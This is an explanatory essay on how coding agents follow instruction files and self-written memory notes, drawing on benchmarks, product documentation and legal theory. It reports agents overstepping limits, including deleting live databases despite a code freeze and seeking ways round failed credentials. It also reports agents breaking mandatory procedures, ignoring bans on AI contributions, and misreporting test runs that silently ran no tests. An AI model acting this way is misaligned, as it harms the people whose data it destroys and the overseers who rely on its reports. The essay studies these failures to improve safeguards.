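Withholding the password is a cruder rule, though. It also prevents the agent from looking at live data to diagnose a bug, unless the developers create a read-only account. And the agent could still change the database indirectly by writing a migration, a script that changes the database's structure, which the library's release system would later run on the live database with its own password. A reviewer would have to catch the migration, or the agent would have to recognize that the sentence also covers changes that happen later.

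The two versions therefore work better together. An agent that runs into an unexplained refusal may look for a way around it, as the PocketOS agent did when its credentials failed. With the sentence, the agent at least knows that the refusal is deliberate.

### Marking mandatory rules apart from advice

An instruction file usually lists rules of this kind alongside mild preferences. Developers often write the important rules in capitals, but that doesn't prevent an agent from breaking them.

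*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) studies how agents treat mixed instructions. It presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract the explicit rules from an agent's prompt. Other model calls then score how well the agent followed those rules, using the full record of a session, called a trace. The team applied AgentPex to 424 traces of simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

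Of the 58 Claude traces that got full marks for the outcome, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedure. In one of these, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flights but never checked that the cancellations had gone through. The 83% may overstate how serious the problem is, because by far the most common breach was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. This breach accounted for 449 of 723 recorded instances and appeared in 128 of the 140 Claude traces. The o4-mini agent made a rarer but more worrying mistake in seven instances, when it changed a customer's account without first verifying who the customer was.

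The models are old, and none of the agents wrote software, so these percentages don't carry over to coding agents. A model also gave the verdicts, although a person who checked 13 of the reported breaches found no false alarms. "Willful" in the title is a figure of speech, since a trace of an agent's actions can't establish that it meant to disobey.

The paper's discussion of a skipped calculator is more relevant to instruction files. The prompt required the agent to use a calculator tool, but the agent sometimes did the sums in its reply, as in $248 + $259 = $507. That answer is correct, and a developer might be glad to save a step. But the prompt didn't specify whether the calculator was a strict requirement or a precaution for harder sums. Sharma and colleagues propose replacing such prompts with structured policies that separate mandatory constraints from optional guidance.

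AGENTS.md could do this with two headings. They would mainly help developers, who could go through the mandatory list and ask what would stop the agent from breaking each rule. If nothing would stop it from changing the production database, they would know to fix that first. The headings alone wouldn't make the model obey, any more than Lemkin's instructions did. A harness could also read the list and refuse to start until each item had a hook or permission setting attached, but the current format has no field for this.

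### Rules that need judgement

The developers would find no reliable mechanism for many important rules, such as the library's ban on card numbers in logs. In SWE-CC, Dang and colleagues found that only 989 of the 1,759 policies they extracted concerned something a program could inspect. That excludes about 44% before considering whether a rule was mandatory, and the count doesn't include norms that nobody has managed to state exactly.

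Sharma and colleagues suggest having a second model check compliance with rules of this kind. Their tool, AgentPex, takes about two minutes and two cents per trace, so cost is hardly an obstacle. But it detects breaches after the session, which is too late for a deleted database, and it doesn't repair them. The team also warns that developers will stop paying attention if the tool reports every small style lapse alongside serious security breaches.

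This reply is right about most of what a team expects of its members, but it is weaker for actions that can't be undone. Deciding whether a particular deletion is sensible takes judgement, but developers can set whether the agent's account is able to delete at all, without anticipating every reason an agent might have for doing so. In all four deletions described here, the agent had access to live data that its task didn't require it to destroy.

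Lemkin's freeze falls somewhere between the two. It allowed changes he approved, and a colleague would also have known that reading a file was fine and that a security hole might justify a phone call. Replit's planned chat-only mode makes no such distinctions and rules out all changes. If something urgent comes up, the user has to notice it and switch the mode off, so a person makes the judgement that the agent failed to make.

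## Project memory that the agent writes for itself

Lemkin declared his freeze in chat, and an instruction in chat normally lasts only as long as the session. Some harnesses now let the agent save such instructions in project memory, a set of notes about a project that carries over between sessions. In Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, the agent writes these notes itself, often without being asked. This saves developers from repeating themselves, but it also lets the agent turn a remark about one task into a rule for every task.

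### A correction that became a rule

Suppose a developer of the library's booking website asks an agent to test a new reminder email. The agent is about to run the test on the live site, so the developer types "use the staging server for this". The staging server runs a separate copy of the website. The developer doesn't explain that the live site would email real readers. The agent saves the note "Use the staging server, not the live site."

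A month later the developer asks how many rooms readers booked last week. The agent has the note in its context, counts the bookings on the staging server and reports a number far too low. When the agent wrote the note, a nightly job copied all live bookings to staging, but the team switched that job off last Tuesday. No command fails and the number looks believable, so the developer may well pass it on.

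The developer's "for this" limited the correction to the trial email, but the note over-generalised by dropping that limit. The note also depended on the nightly copy, which has since stopped. If the copy had still been running, the count would have been nearly right. The note also left out the reason for the correction. If it had mentioned emails to real readers, the agent could have worked out that counting bookings on the live site was fine, because that sends no emails.

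### Claude Code's notes

Claude Code's version, auto memory, is on by default in local sessions. According to Anthropic, Claude saves a note when it judges that the information would be useful in a future conversation, or when the user asks it to remember something. The notes cover the user's role and preferences, feedback (which would include the staging correction), ongoing work and decisions, and where to find information outside the project.

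When saving memories, Claude is now meant to skip anything it can learn from the code or that CLAUDE.md already covers. In June 2026, Anthropic still listed build commands, debugging insights and architecture notes among the things Claude saves. The newer policy resembles the ETH Zurich team's advice to leave out of instruction files anything an agent can find for itself.

The notes are Markdown files in the developer's home directory, with one folder per repository. The developer can read, edit or delete them, but they don't reach colleagues or the developer's other machines. In the library's case, a colleague's agent could still send test emails to real readers, while this developer's agent counts bookings in the wrong place.

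At the start of each session, Claude Code loads an index of the notes, up to 200 lines or 25 KB. The details are in separate files, which the agent opens when needed. This keeps the context small, but it could separate a rule from its reason. If the index line reads "use the staging server" and the explanation about emails is in another file, an agent counting bookings has no obvious reason to open that file.

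Notes don't expire. Claude Code records when the agent wrote each one, so the agent can see that the staging note is a month old, but it can't tell from the date that the nightly copy has stopped. Claude Code reminds the agent to merge or drop stale entries when the index nears its size limit, so pruning depends on how many notes there are, not on whether they are still true. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe any check of the notes against the code, and many notes couldn't be checked that way because Claude mainly saves what the code doesn't show.

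Claude Code also deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes. The staging note can therefore remain after the transcript in which the developer typed "for this" has been deleted.

### Copilot's citations and expiry date

GitHub (2026) described a different approach in a January engineering post. When a Copilot agent discovers something likely to matter for future tasks, it calls a tool to save a memory. Each memory has a subject, a fact, a reason, and citations to the lines of code that support the fact. In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a change notices that a version number must match across three files. It saves that fact, cites the three locations, and gives the reason that a mismatch can cause subtle bugs.

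At the start of a session, Copilot puts the repository's most recent memories into the prompt and tells the agent to check the cited lines before it applies any of them. If the code contradicts a memory, the agent should save a corrected version. If the code supports the memory, the agent renews it. Copilot deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days.

GitHub stores these facts on its own servers and shares them with everyone who has access to both the repository and Copilot Memory, but it creates them only from the work of people with write access. In May 2026 it added personal preferences, "stated or inferred", that apply across all of a user's repositories, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026). Copilot Memory is on by default for individual plans, but companies have to enable it.

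The staging correction could end up in either group. As a personal preference, it would apply to every project the developer works on, an even wider rule than the one in the example. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot checks facts against the code but uses its "best judgment" on whether a preference still applies. A preference can include a direct quotation from the user, so the words "for this" might at least be kept.

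If the note were stored as a repository fact, it would need a citation, and the agent might cite the line in the settings file that contains the staging server's address. A month later that line is still there, so the check succeeds. But the line only shows that the staging server exists, not which tasks should run on it.

The 28-day limit might have removed the note in time. But the 28 days can start again whenever Copilot validates and uses a memory, so a bad rule that comes up every week could last indefinitely, while a good rule that rarely comes up would disappear. If the library's team told Copilot to leave the login page alone in the week when schools register new readers, Copilot would delete that memory long before the next registration week, whereas Claude Code would keep it.

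The harness prompts the model to verify each memory, but the model can skip the check or misjudge the result, as with any other written instruction. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) therefore goes too far when it says that, because of these checks, "stale or inaccurate context is never used".

The two designs involve a trade-off. A fact that the code supports is easy to check, but the agent could often have found it by reading the code. A decision that appears nowhere in the code is harder to check but more valuable to save. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a repository contained two login modules that looked equally suitable, but the team had approved only one. Agents in a new session chose the wrong module every time without memory of that decision, and the right one every time with it.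 There were only five trials, and the researchers asked about the exact decision they had saved, so the experiment shows that a correct and relevant note can help but doesn't measure how often agents write one.

### What GitHub's tests measured

Anthropic's documentation reports no test of whether auto memory improves Claude's work. GitHub has published several tests of its own product, all in the January post.

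In one, engineers planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every case, though GitHub doesn't say how many there were. These are the easiest false memories to catch. The staging note would have an accurate citation and no code that contradicts it, and GitHub reports no test of memories like that.

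GitHub also compared agents with and without memory on developers' everyday work. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Feedback on the agent's code review comments was 77% positive with memory and 75% without. GitHub calls both differences highly significant but gives no sample sizes, and it has an interest in the result.

The merge rate is still a useful measure because a person who merges a pull request has at least had the chance to object if the agent ignored the team's conventions. The ETH Zurich tests couldn't detect that. But a misapplied memory can go unnoticed at the time of the merge. GitHub also ran its tests before it introduced personal preferences, so the 90% figure doesn't cover them, and the staging correction would most naturally become one.

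### Outdated lines and misapplied lessons

Independent researchers have tested other memory systems. They have also tested outdated instruction files, which create much the same problem. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* took three outdated lines from real projects and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 fix bugs with each line left in place, corrected or deleted. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent used the old path.

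| Outdated line | Left in place | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The third line did no harm because none of the bugs required the code it described. An outdated rule like the staging note can sit harmlessly in a file for months until a task requires it.

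The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so the resolve rate wouldn't have revealed the problem. The outdated test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, but the agents had piped its output through another program, which made the failure look like a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the old command, its first check of the fix ran no tests at all. Sonnet also made about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected command, although this difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Deleting the line didn't save Sonnet any work, because it then had to figure out how to run the tests.

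Agents used an old path in 133 runs and told the user about the specific mismatch at the end of only 21 of them. No agent suggested correcting the instruction file, and no agent changed it in any of the 732 runs. The researchers had asked only for a bug fix, so leaving the file unchanged wasn't disobedience, but the next session would start with the same wrong line.

An agent can notice a conflict and still resolve it badly. In 79 of 80 runs in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Claude Code pointed out that the file and the code disagreed, yet about 86% of its choices in those runs followed the outdated file. The paper's explanation is that the file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. Copilot's verification prompt tells the agent which source to follow, much like the one sentence that reversed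 the result in that study. The runs had auto memory switched off, so they don't show whether Claude defers to its own notes in the same way.

The most useful test of memory is *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, worked through earlier tasks from a repository in chronological order while a memory system recorded notes, then attempted a later task with those notes. *MemDev-Bench* tested five add-on memory systems, but not the ones built into Claude Code or Copilot.

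Memory of related earlier tasks raised the agent's average success rate from 35.3% to 39.9% on 133 tasks that it usually failed without memory. The net gain was small because memory turned failure into success in 11.7% of cases but success into failure in 7.1%. When the researchers added unrelated tasks to the history, the first figure stayed about the same but the second rose to 8.0%. On 50 tasks that the agent usually solved anyway, memory made almost no difference overall.

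Chen and colleagues also read failed runs on tasks that the agent had reliably solved without memory, and found 115 in which memory had visibly shaped the mistake. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program or at the wrong stage. The old solution may have been good where it came from, as the staging server was for the email. Even memory from related tasks could cause this kind of failure, because similar tasks can rest on different assumptions.

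With full transcripts of the earlier sessions instead of notes, the agent took about 34% fewer steps than without memory, but had to process several times as much text. The researchers suggest that notes leave out how the agent reached a solution, so it has to work that out again. A note that records "use the staging server" but omits the email loses information in a similar way.

### Agents also edit the shared file

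Agents also edit the instruction files that a project shares. Sharma examined every commit that touched an instruction file in the 52 most-starred projects that had one, and counted 393 of 2,573 (15.3%) as AI-written. A commit counted if its author was an agent's account or its message named an AI as co-author. AI-written commits appeared in 33 of the 52 projects. In August 2026, for example, Claude's account changed the CLAUDE.md of Electron, a framework for desktop apps.

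One project, garrytan/gstack, accounted for 101 of the 393. Without it, AI-written commits made up 6% of the total at the end of 2025. Their share was 8% to 12% in each of the next three quarters and reached 22% from 1 October to 27 November 2026.

The count misses undeclared AI help, so the true share of commits is probably higher. But some of the rise could come from tools labeling their commits more often. Claude Code adds a co-author line by default, and Claude wrote 196 of the 292 commits outside gstack. The figures also don't show who thought of the rules. A developer may have dictated a line, or the agent may have corrected a folder name while moving the folder.

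These edits are consistent with the experiment in which no agent repaired an outdated line. Agents can maintain instruction files when asked to, but they don't reliably do so during other work. Developers could also ask agents to report conflicts. The sentence that gave the code precedence over the outdated file also told the agents to list any conflicts in their final reply, and they did so in all 160 runs. Claude Code now has an audit command that looks for outdated or contradictory instructions and proposes edits, but changes nothing until the developer agrees.

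Without a routine like this, many files go unmaintained. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* cites a finding that 73.8% of the AI configuration files in 441 company repositories had never changed after the first commit.

### When the agent drafts its own rules

When an agent writes a note for itself, it records its own understanding of what a person decided, whereas a rule in an instruction file normally records the decision itself. In the next session, both are in the context as guidance. If the agent misunderstood a correction from the developer, the misunderstanding looks like something the developer wants. The same model reads the note and has no independent account of the conversation to check it against.

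The staging note at least made the agent too cautious. Suppose instead that the developer had typed "go ahead, use the live server for this" and the agent had saved "the live server is fine to use". The developer gave permission once, but the note records a standing exemption from a rule that may protect real data. The agent needs no motive to do this, since it is again misjudging how far an instruction applies. Saved permissions therefore deserve more scrutiny than saved restrictions, and the risk of recording them too broadly is another reason to protect a production database by withholding its password.

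Memory will probably have the same gap as instruction files that grow by small corrections, because an agent can't save a correction for a mistake nobody noticed.

Human review can catch some of this. When an agent changes AGENTS.md in a pull request, a colleague can ask what the new rule is for, narrow it or reject it. Claude's private notes don't go through this review, although the developer can open them. Copilot's repository facts reach other people without a pull request, and owners can delete them afterwards. GitHub (2026) has made it easier to check a memory before it is stored, because the permission prompt now shows whether it will be a personal preference or a fact visible to all contributors.

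Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* recommends moving a local note into the project's documentation or instruction files once it has proved stable and useful to the team. The developer should check the note against the code, put the change through normal review, and then update or remove the private copy so that the two don't diverge. Microsoft also describes an experimental setting that stores Copilot's memories in a file inside the repository. The team could then use version control to see each memory's history and undo a bad one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that coding agents' memory has generally not used the rollback that version control provides.

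Review is less good at catching notes that are too broad, though. A colleague who sees "Use the staging server, not the live site" in a pull request would probably approve it because it looks like a sensible rule. Only the developer who made the correction knows that it was about one email, so that developer is the best person to review the note, ideally when the agent saves it. Reviewing changes also misses notes that have become outdated, because their text hasn't changed and so doesn't appear in a pull request.

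A better note would give later readers something to check:

```
When testing emails, send them from the staging server.
Reason: the live site would email real readers.
Source: the developer typed "use the staging server for this"
while testing the reminder email, 12 October.
```

The first line restores the limit, the second lets an agent judge a case that the developer didn't foresee, and the last two preserve what the developer typed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly recommends that a whole memory system keep the original record unchanged and derive its notes from it. The system can then use the record to correct a wrong note, whereas rewriting notes in place may lose the information needed to correct them.

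A little evidence suggests that keeping the original wording helps agents a lot. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) gave agents tasks that depended on details from earlier sessions. Agents without memory passed 21 of 180 attempts, those with a plain verbatim record passed 82, and those with a system that added organised notes to the raw record passed 83. Many tasks required reproducing an exact string, which favours verbatim storage, so the result may not apply to rules that need interpretation.

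Explaining a rule also takes up space, and in the `@tracked` experiments, giving a reason didn't reliably make agents follow a rule more often. But the staging agent followed its rule perfectly. It had no way to tell that the rule didn't apply. To provide one in advance, a developer fixing a reminder email would have had to foresee a question about room bookings.

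## Expectations that surface only in code review, and the limits of writing norms down

Few teams can foresee all their expectations, and colleagues often state one for the first time in code review, when they object to a finished change. Two benchmarks from 2026, SWE-Gate and SWE-Shield, collect such objections and test whether agents' work would satisfy them. Unlike the contribution policies in SWE-CC, these expectations come from reviewers' comments, and many had probably never appeared in a guide.

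*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang et al., 2026) describes a code review at Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A contributor wanted Pydantic to omit certain extra fields when it writes data out. The first version worked, but a reviewer pointed out that it changed a public interface and could break other people's programs. The contributor added a new parameter instead, as the reviewer suggested.

Django's developers took much longer to discover one of their expectations. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a bug that produced duplicate database results. The maintainers accepted a fix that called `distinct()`, which removes duplicates, and it passed every test. They later reverted it because `distinct()` didn't handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports. The bug stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers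 of a new pull request compared three solutions and chose the one that used `Exists()`. When Yu and colleagues gave the same bug to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it also used `distinct()` and passed all the benchmark's tests.

### Turning review comments into tests

To build SWE-Gate, He and colleagues collected merged pull requests from well-established Python projects. A language model split each review comment into separate requests and recorded the problem, the change the reviewer wanted and the reason. The researchers discarded requests about formatting, naming, documentation and workflow, along with any too vague to test. They kept a request only if a programmer could plausibly fix the bug and still violate it.

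Dang and colleagues then moved each request to a different project where it would also make sense. An agent planted a bug there and wrote two tests, one for the bug and one for the reviewer's requirement. It also wrote two sample fixes. One passed only the bug test, showing that a working fix could violate the requirement, and the other passed both, showing that the requirement could be met. This produced 303 tasks in 75 repositories. The team lists these as 303 policies, but there are probably fewer distinct expectations, because one review comment can lead to several tasks.

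SWE-Shield ties each expectation to the project it came from. Yu and colleagues had a model read review threads six comments at a time and extract the design suggestions. The model compared the code before and after the review to judge whether the contributor had adopted each suggestion. It then merged related suggestions into constraints, each listing a problem, one or more acceptable solutions and when each solution applies. This produced 10,885 constraints from six projects. Two annotators checked the constraints that seemed relevant to the benchmark's bugs and feature requests, and kept 1,787 links between constraints and 495 issues.

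### How agents did

He and colleagues ran four models on every SWE-Gate task, once without the reviewer's requirement in the prompt and once with it. Each cell in the table lists the two figures in that order.

| Model | Fixed the bug | Share of those fixes that met the requirement | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6%, 74.9% | 54.6%, 70.5% | 41.3%, 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6%, 61.7% | 50.7%, 64.2% | 36.3%, 39.6% |
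| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0%, 66.7% | 54.2%, 64.4% | 38.0%, 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8%, 9.2% | 20.8%, 46.4% | 3.3%, 4.3% |

Even when told the requirement, the agents broke it in 221 of the 644 fixes that passed the functional tests. Telling them helped, but less than the middle column suggests. GPT-5.4-mini's share rose by 13.5 points largely because it fixed 30 fewer bugs, and it completed only ten more tasks in full (120 instead of 110). GPT-5.5 had a much larger gain in full completions and fixed almost as many bugs as it did without the requirement. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so differences of a few points could be chance.

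The figures don't show how often agents' work would fail an ordinary review, because He and colleagues left out every requirement that any reasonable fix would satisfy, and such requirements are presumably common.

SWE-Shield used three language models to vote on whether each patch respected the constraints, because most constraints depend too much on context to check with a test. Human experts disagreed with about a fifth of the verdicts in a sample. Across seven combinations of agent and model, 36% to 43% of patches violated at least one applicable constraint, and 33% to 50% satisfied all applicable constraints. No constraint applied to the rest. Patches that passed the tests were not detectably more likely to satisfy the constraints than patches that failed.

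Yu and colleagues also write that fewer than half of the resolved issues fully satisfied the design constraints. This is true of six of the seven combinations, but it understates how well the agents did, because the other resolved issues include those where no constraint applied. They also found that some of the developers' own accepted patches didn't fully follow the constraints. A team evidently lets some of these expectations go, and a violation is not always a reason to reject a change.

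In a further experiment, the agents received the constraints and revised their first attempts, as a contributor might after a review. The share of patches that violated a constraint fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models also passed slightly fewer tests after revising.

The benchmarks test only expectations that a reviewer had already put into words, so they can't settle whether instruction files could in principle replace tacit understanding. The argument that the files couldn't is that a team has too many expectations to list, that its members notice some of them only when somebody breaks them, that a rule doesn't settle its own exceptions, and that a partial list may suggest that anything left out isn't required.

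### Too many expectations to list

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain but don't, perhaps because they haven't realised that the other person lacks it. The Pydantic reviewer's comment expresses knowledge of this kind. Collective tacit knowledge is harder to pass on because people acquire it only by taking part in the life of a group.

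A team would have many unwritten expectations even if all of them were relational. Yu and colleagues extracted their 10,885 constraints from reviews related to only about 600 issues. Many of the constraints are probably near-duplicates, and later checks removed most of them as irrelevant to the benchmark. But 590 of the 1,787 remaining links are for Django. Unless many of those links repeat the same constraints, a file with one line per constraint would be far longer than the 200 lines Anthropic recommends. Eliav's essay experiment suggests that models would lose track of so many rules anyway.

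The best reply is that models learn general conventions in training, so a file only has to list where the project departs from them. The results largely support this. Agents in SWE-CC already followed most Python style policies without being given a list of them. In SWE-Gate, more than half of GPT-5.5's working fixes met a requirement it had not been shown, even though He and colleagues had chosen requirements that a reasonable fix could break.

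H. L. A. Hart begins "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, by observing that a large society can't give each person separate directions for every occasion. It has to use general standards, which work only because people can generally recognise which cases fall under them. In the same way, "don't break code that depends on ours" can replace hundreds of specific entries in an instruction file if the agent can recognise which changes would break that code.

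However, training can't supply the departures themselves. Yu and colleagues give the example of a Django function that locks a file. Django's reviewers wanted it to catch only `BlockingIOError` and let all other errors through, to preserve behaviour that existing programs rely on. Agents consistently caught the whole family of operating-system errors instead. Both choices are common in Python, so general knowledge of the language doesn't reveal which one Django's reviewers would insist on.

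Such blind spots may be fewer than the violation rates suggest. When Yu and colleagues compared four models on the same issues, the models together violated 377 different constraints, but only 35 of these were violated by all four. For most of the others, at least one model either did what the reviewers wanted or wrote a patch to which the constraint didn't apply. Some violations may therefore come from inconsistency rather than missing local knowledge, and a longer instruction file wouldn't fix those.

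### Expectations people notice only on a breach

Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. If some of a team's standards are like this, even a diligent team can't write them into a file in advance, because the people who hold them don't know them as sentences.

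Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, makes this case for software in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He describes a group that wanted to extend a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, written by another group. The second group received the complete code, extensive design notes and personal advice. In several major cases, it still proposed additions that would have worked but ignored the compiler's existing structure and destroyed its simplicity. The first group spotted these cases "instantly" and suggested simple alternatives. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without the first group's help, the original structure was still visible but buried under additions.

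Naur concludes that programmers have a "theory" of their program, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory in this sense can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory can see which existing part of a program a new demand resembles. Naur argues that nobody can write this ability down as rules, because these similarities, like those between faces or tunes, have no fixed criteria. He therefore considers it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. An agent that starts each session with only the repository's text has to attempt something very similar.

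Naur accepts that a programmer without the theory can make a change that works, so the fact that agents can modify programs doesn't refute him. He argues that the same change can usually be made in many correct ways, some of which fit the design while others are patches added onto it. A benchmark that only runs tests passes both kinds. The high pass rates and frequent design violations in SWE-Shield are roughly what he would have predicted.

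Naur's compiler story is weaker evidence that norms cannot be written down. He says the documentation discussed the relevant features "at length", so the first group had written down at least part of what the second group missed, and the second group failed to apply it. The first group could also easily explain what was wrong with a bad design once they saw it. An August draft from Invent with Python (2025) disagrees with Naur on similar grounds, arguing that documentation falls short because organisations neglect it once the software works. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics objects that the theory is spread across people, source files, documentation and running systems, rather than held only in programmers' heads. If so, an agent that can read the files and run the system has access to a good part of it.

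More practically, review comments can become rules. The reviewer who notices a breach states the expectation, and somebody can copy it into the instruction file. SWE-Gate shows that this is possible even across projects, since its requirements started as comments in one repository and became testable rules in another. It also suggests how much the practice might help, as GPT-5.5 completed 35 more of the 303 tasks when the prompt included the requirement.

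The gain would probably be smaller in a real project. The agents in SWE-Gate received a single requirement that was certain to apply, whereas a rule in a file competes with all the others. A rule also helps only if the same issue comes up again. A comment about PostgreSQL and duplicates may never be relevant to another change, and a rule based on it would then only take up space. Even a relevant rule can't prevent the breach that prompted it. This matters little for an awkward error message, which a reviewer can send back, but much more for a deleted database, where the earlier argument for withholding the password applies.

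Neither benchmark tests Polanyi's point directly. Both teams discarded comments that they couldn't state precisely, and He and colleagues also discarded those that a program couldn't check. A remark such as "this feels like the wrong place for it" would have been excluded. Such remarks make up an unknown share of code review, but they would be the hardest part to turn into rules.

Some expectations also don't exist until the review. The Django developers chose `Exists()` by comparing it with two alternatives, so they probably hadn't wanted it beforehand. They did already expect a fix to work on every database Django supports. A better instruction file could have included that expectation, but the team had to decide on `Exists()` when the problem arose.

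### A rule and its exceptions

In a 1957 lecture, Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but he asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra of uncertainty".

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, quotes the passage and argues that a rule's words don't settle even the clear cases. In his counterexample, local people want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out. To decide, one has to ask what the rule is for.

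Instruction files have both problems. The library's AGENTS.md forbids changing the `readers` table. Deleting a column is clearly a change. Adding an index, which speeds up searches without altering the data, is in the penumbra. Fuller's kind of case arises if a developer from the team that owns the table asks the agent to convert the card numbers to text. The rule's wording clearly forbids this, but the reason for it, that another team owns the table, no longer applies.

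The library's developers could add these exceptions to the file. Hart's account of what he came to call open texture implies that they would never finish, because people who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they would want in the cases they didn't foresee. A general rule about when to make exceptions doesn't solve the problem. Naur, again following Ryle, points out that people can follow a rule more or less intelligently. If intelligence consisted of following rules, following those rules intelligently would require further rules, and so on without end.

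*H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* notes that Hart thought this was an advantage, since it lets people interpret a rule reasonably in situations its authors never imagined. A team benefits only if whoever applies the rule interprets it reasonably, which for coding agents depends on how well the model judges the rule's purpose. The agents that ignored bans on AI contributions, for instance, made an exception that no QEMU maintainer would have granted.

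An agent can ask about a doubtful case instead of resolving it alone. This is the strongest of the four replies because nobody needs to have foreseen the case. A developer can answer a question about the index in a few seconds. If the question comes up often, the answer can go into the file; otherwise, nobody has to write a rule.

But the agent has to notice that there is something to ask about. The second group in Naur's story learned that its designs were bad only because it sent them to the first group for review. A team could similarly have an agent submit a short plan before any large or unusual change. Before the agent writes any code, a reviewer can then object to something that the agent would never have thought to raise.

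The benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) tests whether agents can take on the responsibilities of a very senior engineer. Even the strongest agents pass only about half their attempts. More than half of the criteria an attempt must meet concern something other than working code, and an agent can fail by not flagging a risk or by overstating what it has done. The headline results don't show how often asking a question would have prevented a failure, but they suggest that agents can't yet be relied on to bring up everything a developer would want to know.

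Asking questions also takes time, and an agent that asks about every line of its instruction file is barely more useful than no agent. An agent that works overnight has nobody to ask, so it could do the part of the task that is clearly allowed and list the open question in the pull request.

### What a partial list implies

A list can also mislead through what it leaves out. If the library's file has nine rules and none mentions accessibility for blind readers, an agent could treat accessibility as optional. Lawyers have a maxim for this inference, that mentioning one thing excludes the others. If agents read instruction files this way, a team might be worse off with a few rules than with none, because with no rules the agent would at least follow its general habits.

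No study discussed so far has tested whether agents reason this way. A researcher could do so by giving agents half of a project's rules and checking whether they follow the other half less often than agents with no file at all. SWE-Gate provides only weak, indirect evidence. All four models fixed fewer bugs, some slightly and some considerably, when the prompt also contained a reviewer's requirement. Stating one demand may have drawn effort away from another, but this doesn't show that the models concluded the other demand didn't matter.

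Contract law has long dealt with incomplete lists, since no contract states everything the parties expect. American states have adopted versions of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for sales and other business transactions. Section 1-303, as enacted in the West Virginia Legislature's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade*, allows three kinds of unwritten practice to explain or supplement an agreement. The last column of the table gives a possible repository counterpart for each.

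| Source, in order of priority | In a contract | For a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Express terms | What the agreement states | The request and the instruction file |
| Course of performance | How a party has repeatedly acted under this agreement while the other knew and didn't object | Changes the team has knowingly merged since it wrote the rule |
| Course of dealing | How the same parties acted in earlier transactions | Older code and reviews in the same project |
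| Usage of trade | A practice so regular in a place or trade that people can expect it | General conventions of the language or framework |

The statute requires reading the sources as consistent "whenever reasonable", so the order matters, and express terms prevail, only when no such reading exists. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* for section 2-202 also reject the assumption that a document that is final on some matters covers everything the parties agreed. Established practices were "taken for granted when the document was phrased", and they remain part of its meaning unless the parties "carefully negated" them.

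A dispute over asphalt shows how much an unwritten custom can affect a written contract. According to Judge Hoffman's 1981 federal appeals court opinion, Nanakuli, a paving contractor in Hawaii, had bought all its asphalt from Shell since 1963. In January 1974 Shell raised the price from $44 to $76 a ton. Nanakuli argued that suppliers in Hawaii's paving trade customarily protected their customers from sudden increases on work they had already priced, and that Shell owed it the old price on 7,200 tons. The contract had no such term and set the price at whatever Shell had posted on the day of delivery. The jury nevertheless awarded Nanakuli $220,800. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but the appeals court reinstated it. According to the case notes in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* for an earlier version of section 1-303, the custom could reasonably be read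 as consistent with the written price.

This approach gives the strongest reply to the worry about incomplete instruction files. Existing code shows the local conventions, including those the file omits. If every page of the library's website already has text descriptions for its images, an agent that adds a page should add them too, even if the file doesn't mention accessibility. If the developers want to drop the practice in some folder, they should write that down, as they did when they exempted prototypes from tests. A line at the top of the file could also tell agents that the list is incomplete and that the surrounding code and ordinary good practice still apply.

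The statute also deals sensibly with outdated rules by letting a course of performance show that the parties have waived or modified a written term. By analogy, if the library's team has merged fifty changes that use a new logging function, the line in AGENTS.md about the old one probably no longer applies. In the experiments on outdated files, agents mostly followed the written line anyway, unless they were told to prefer the current code.

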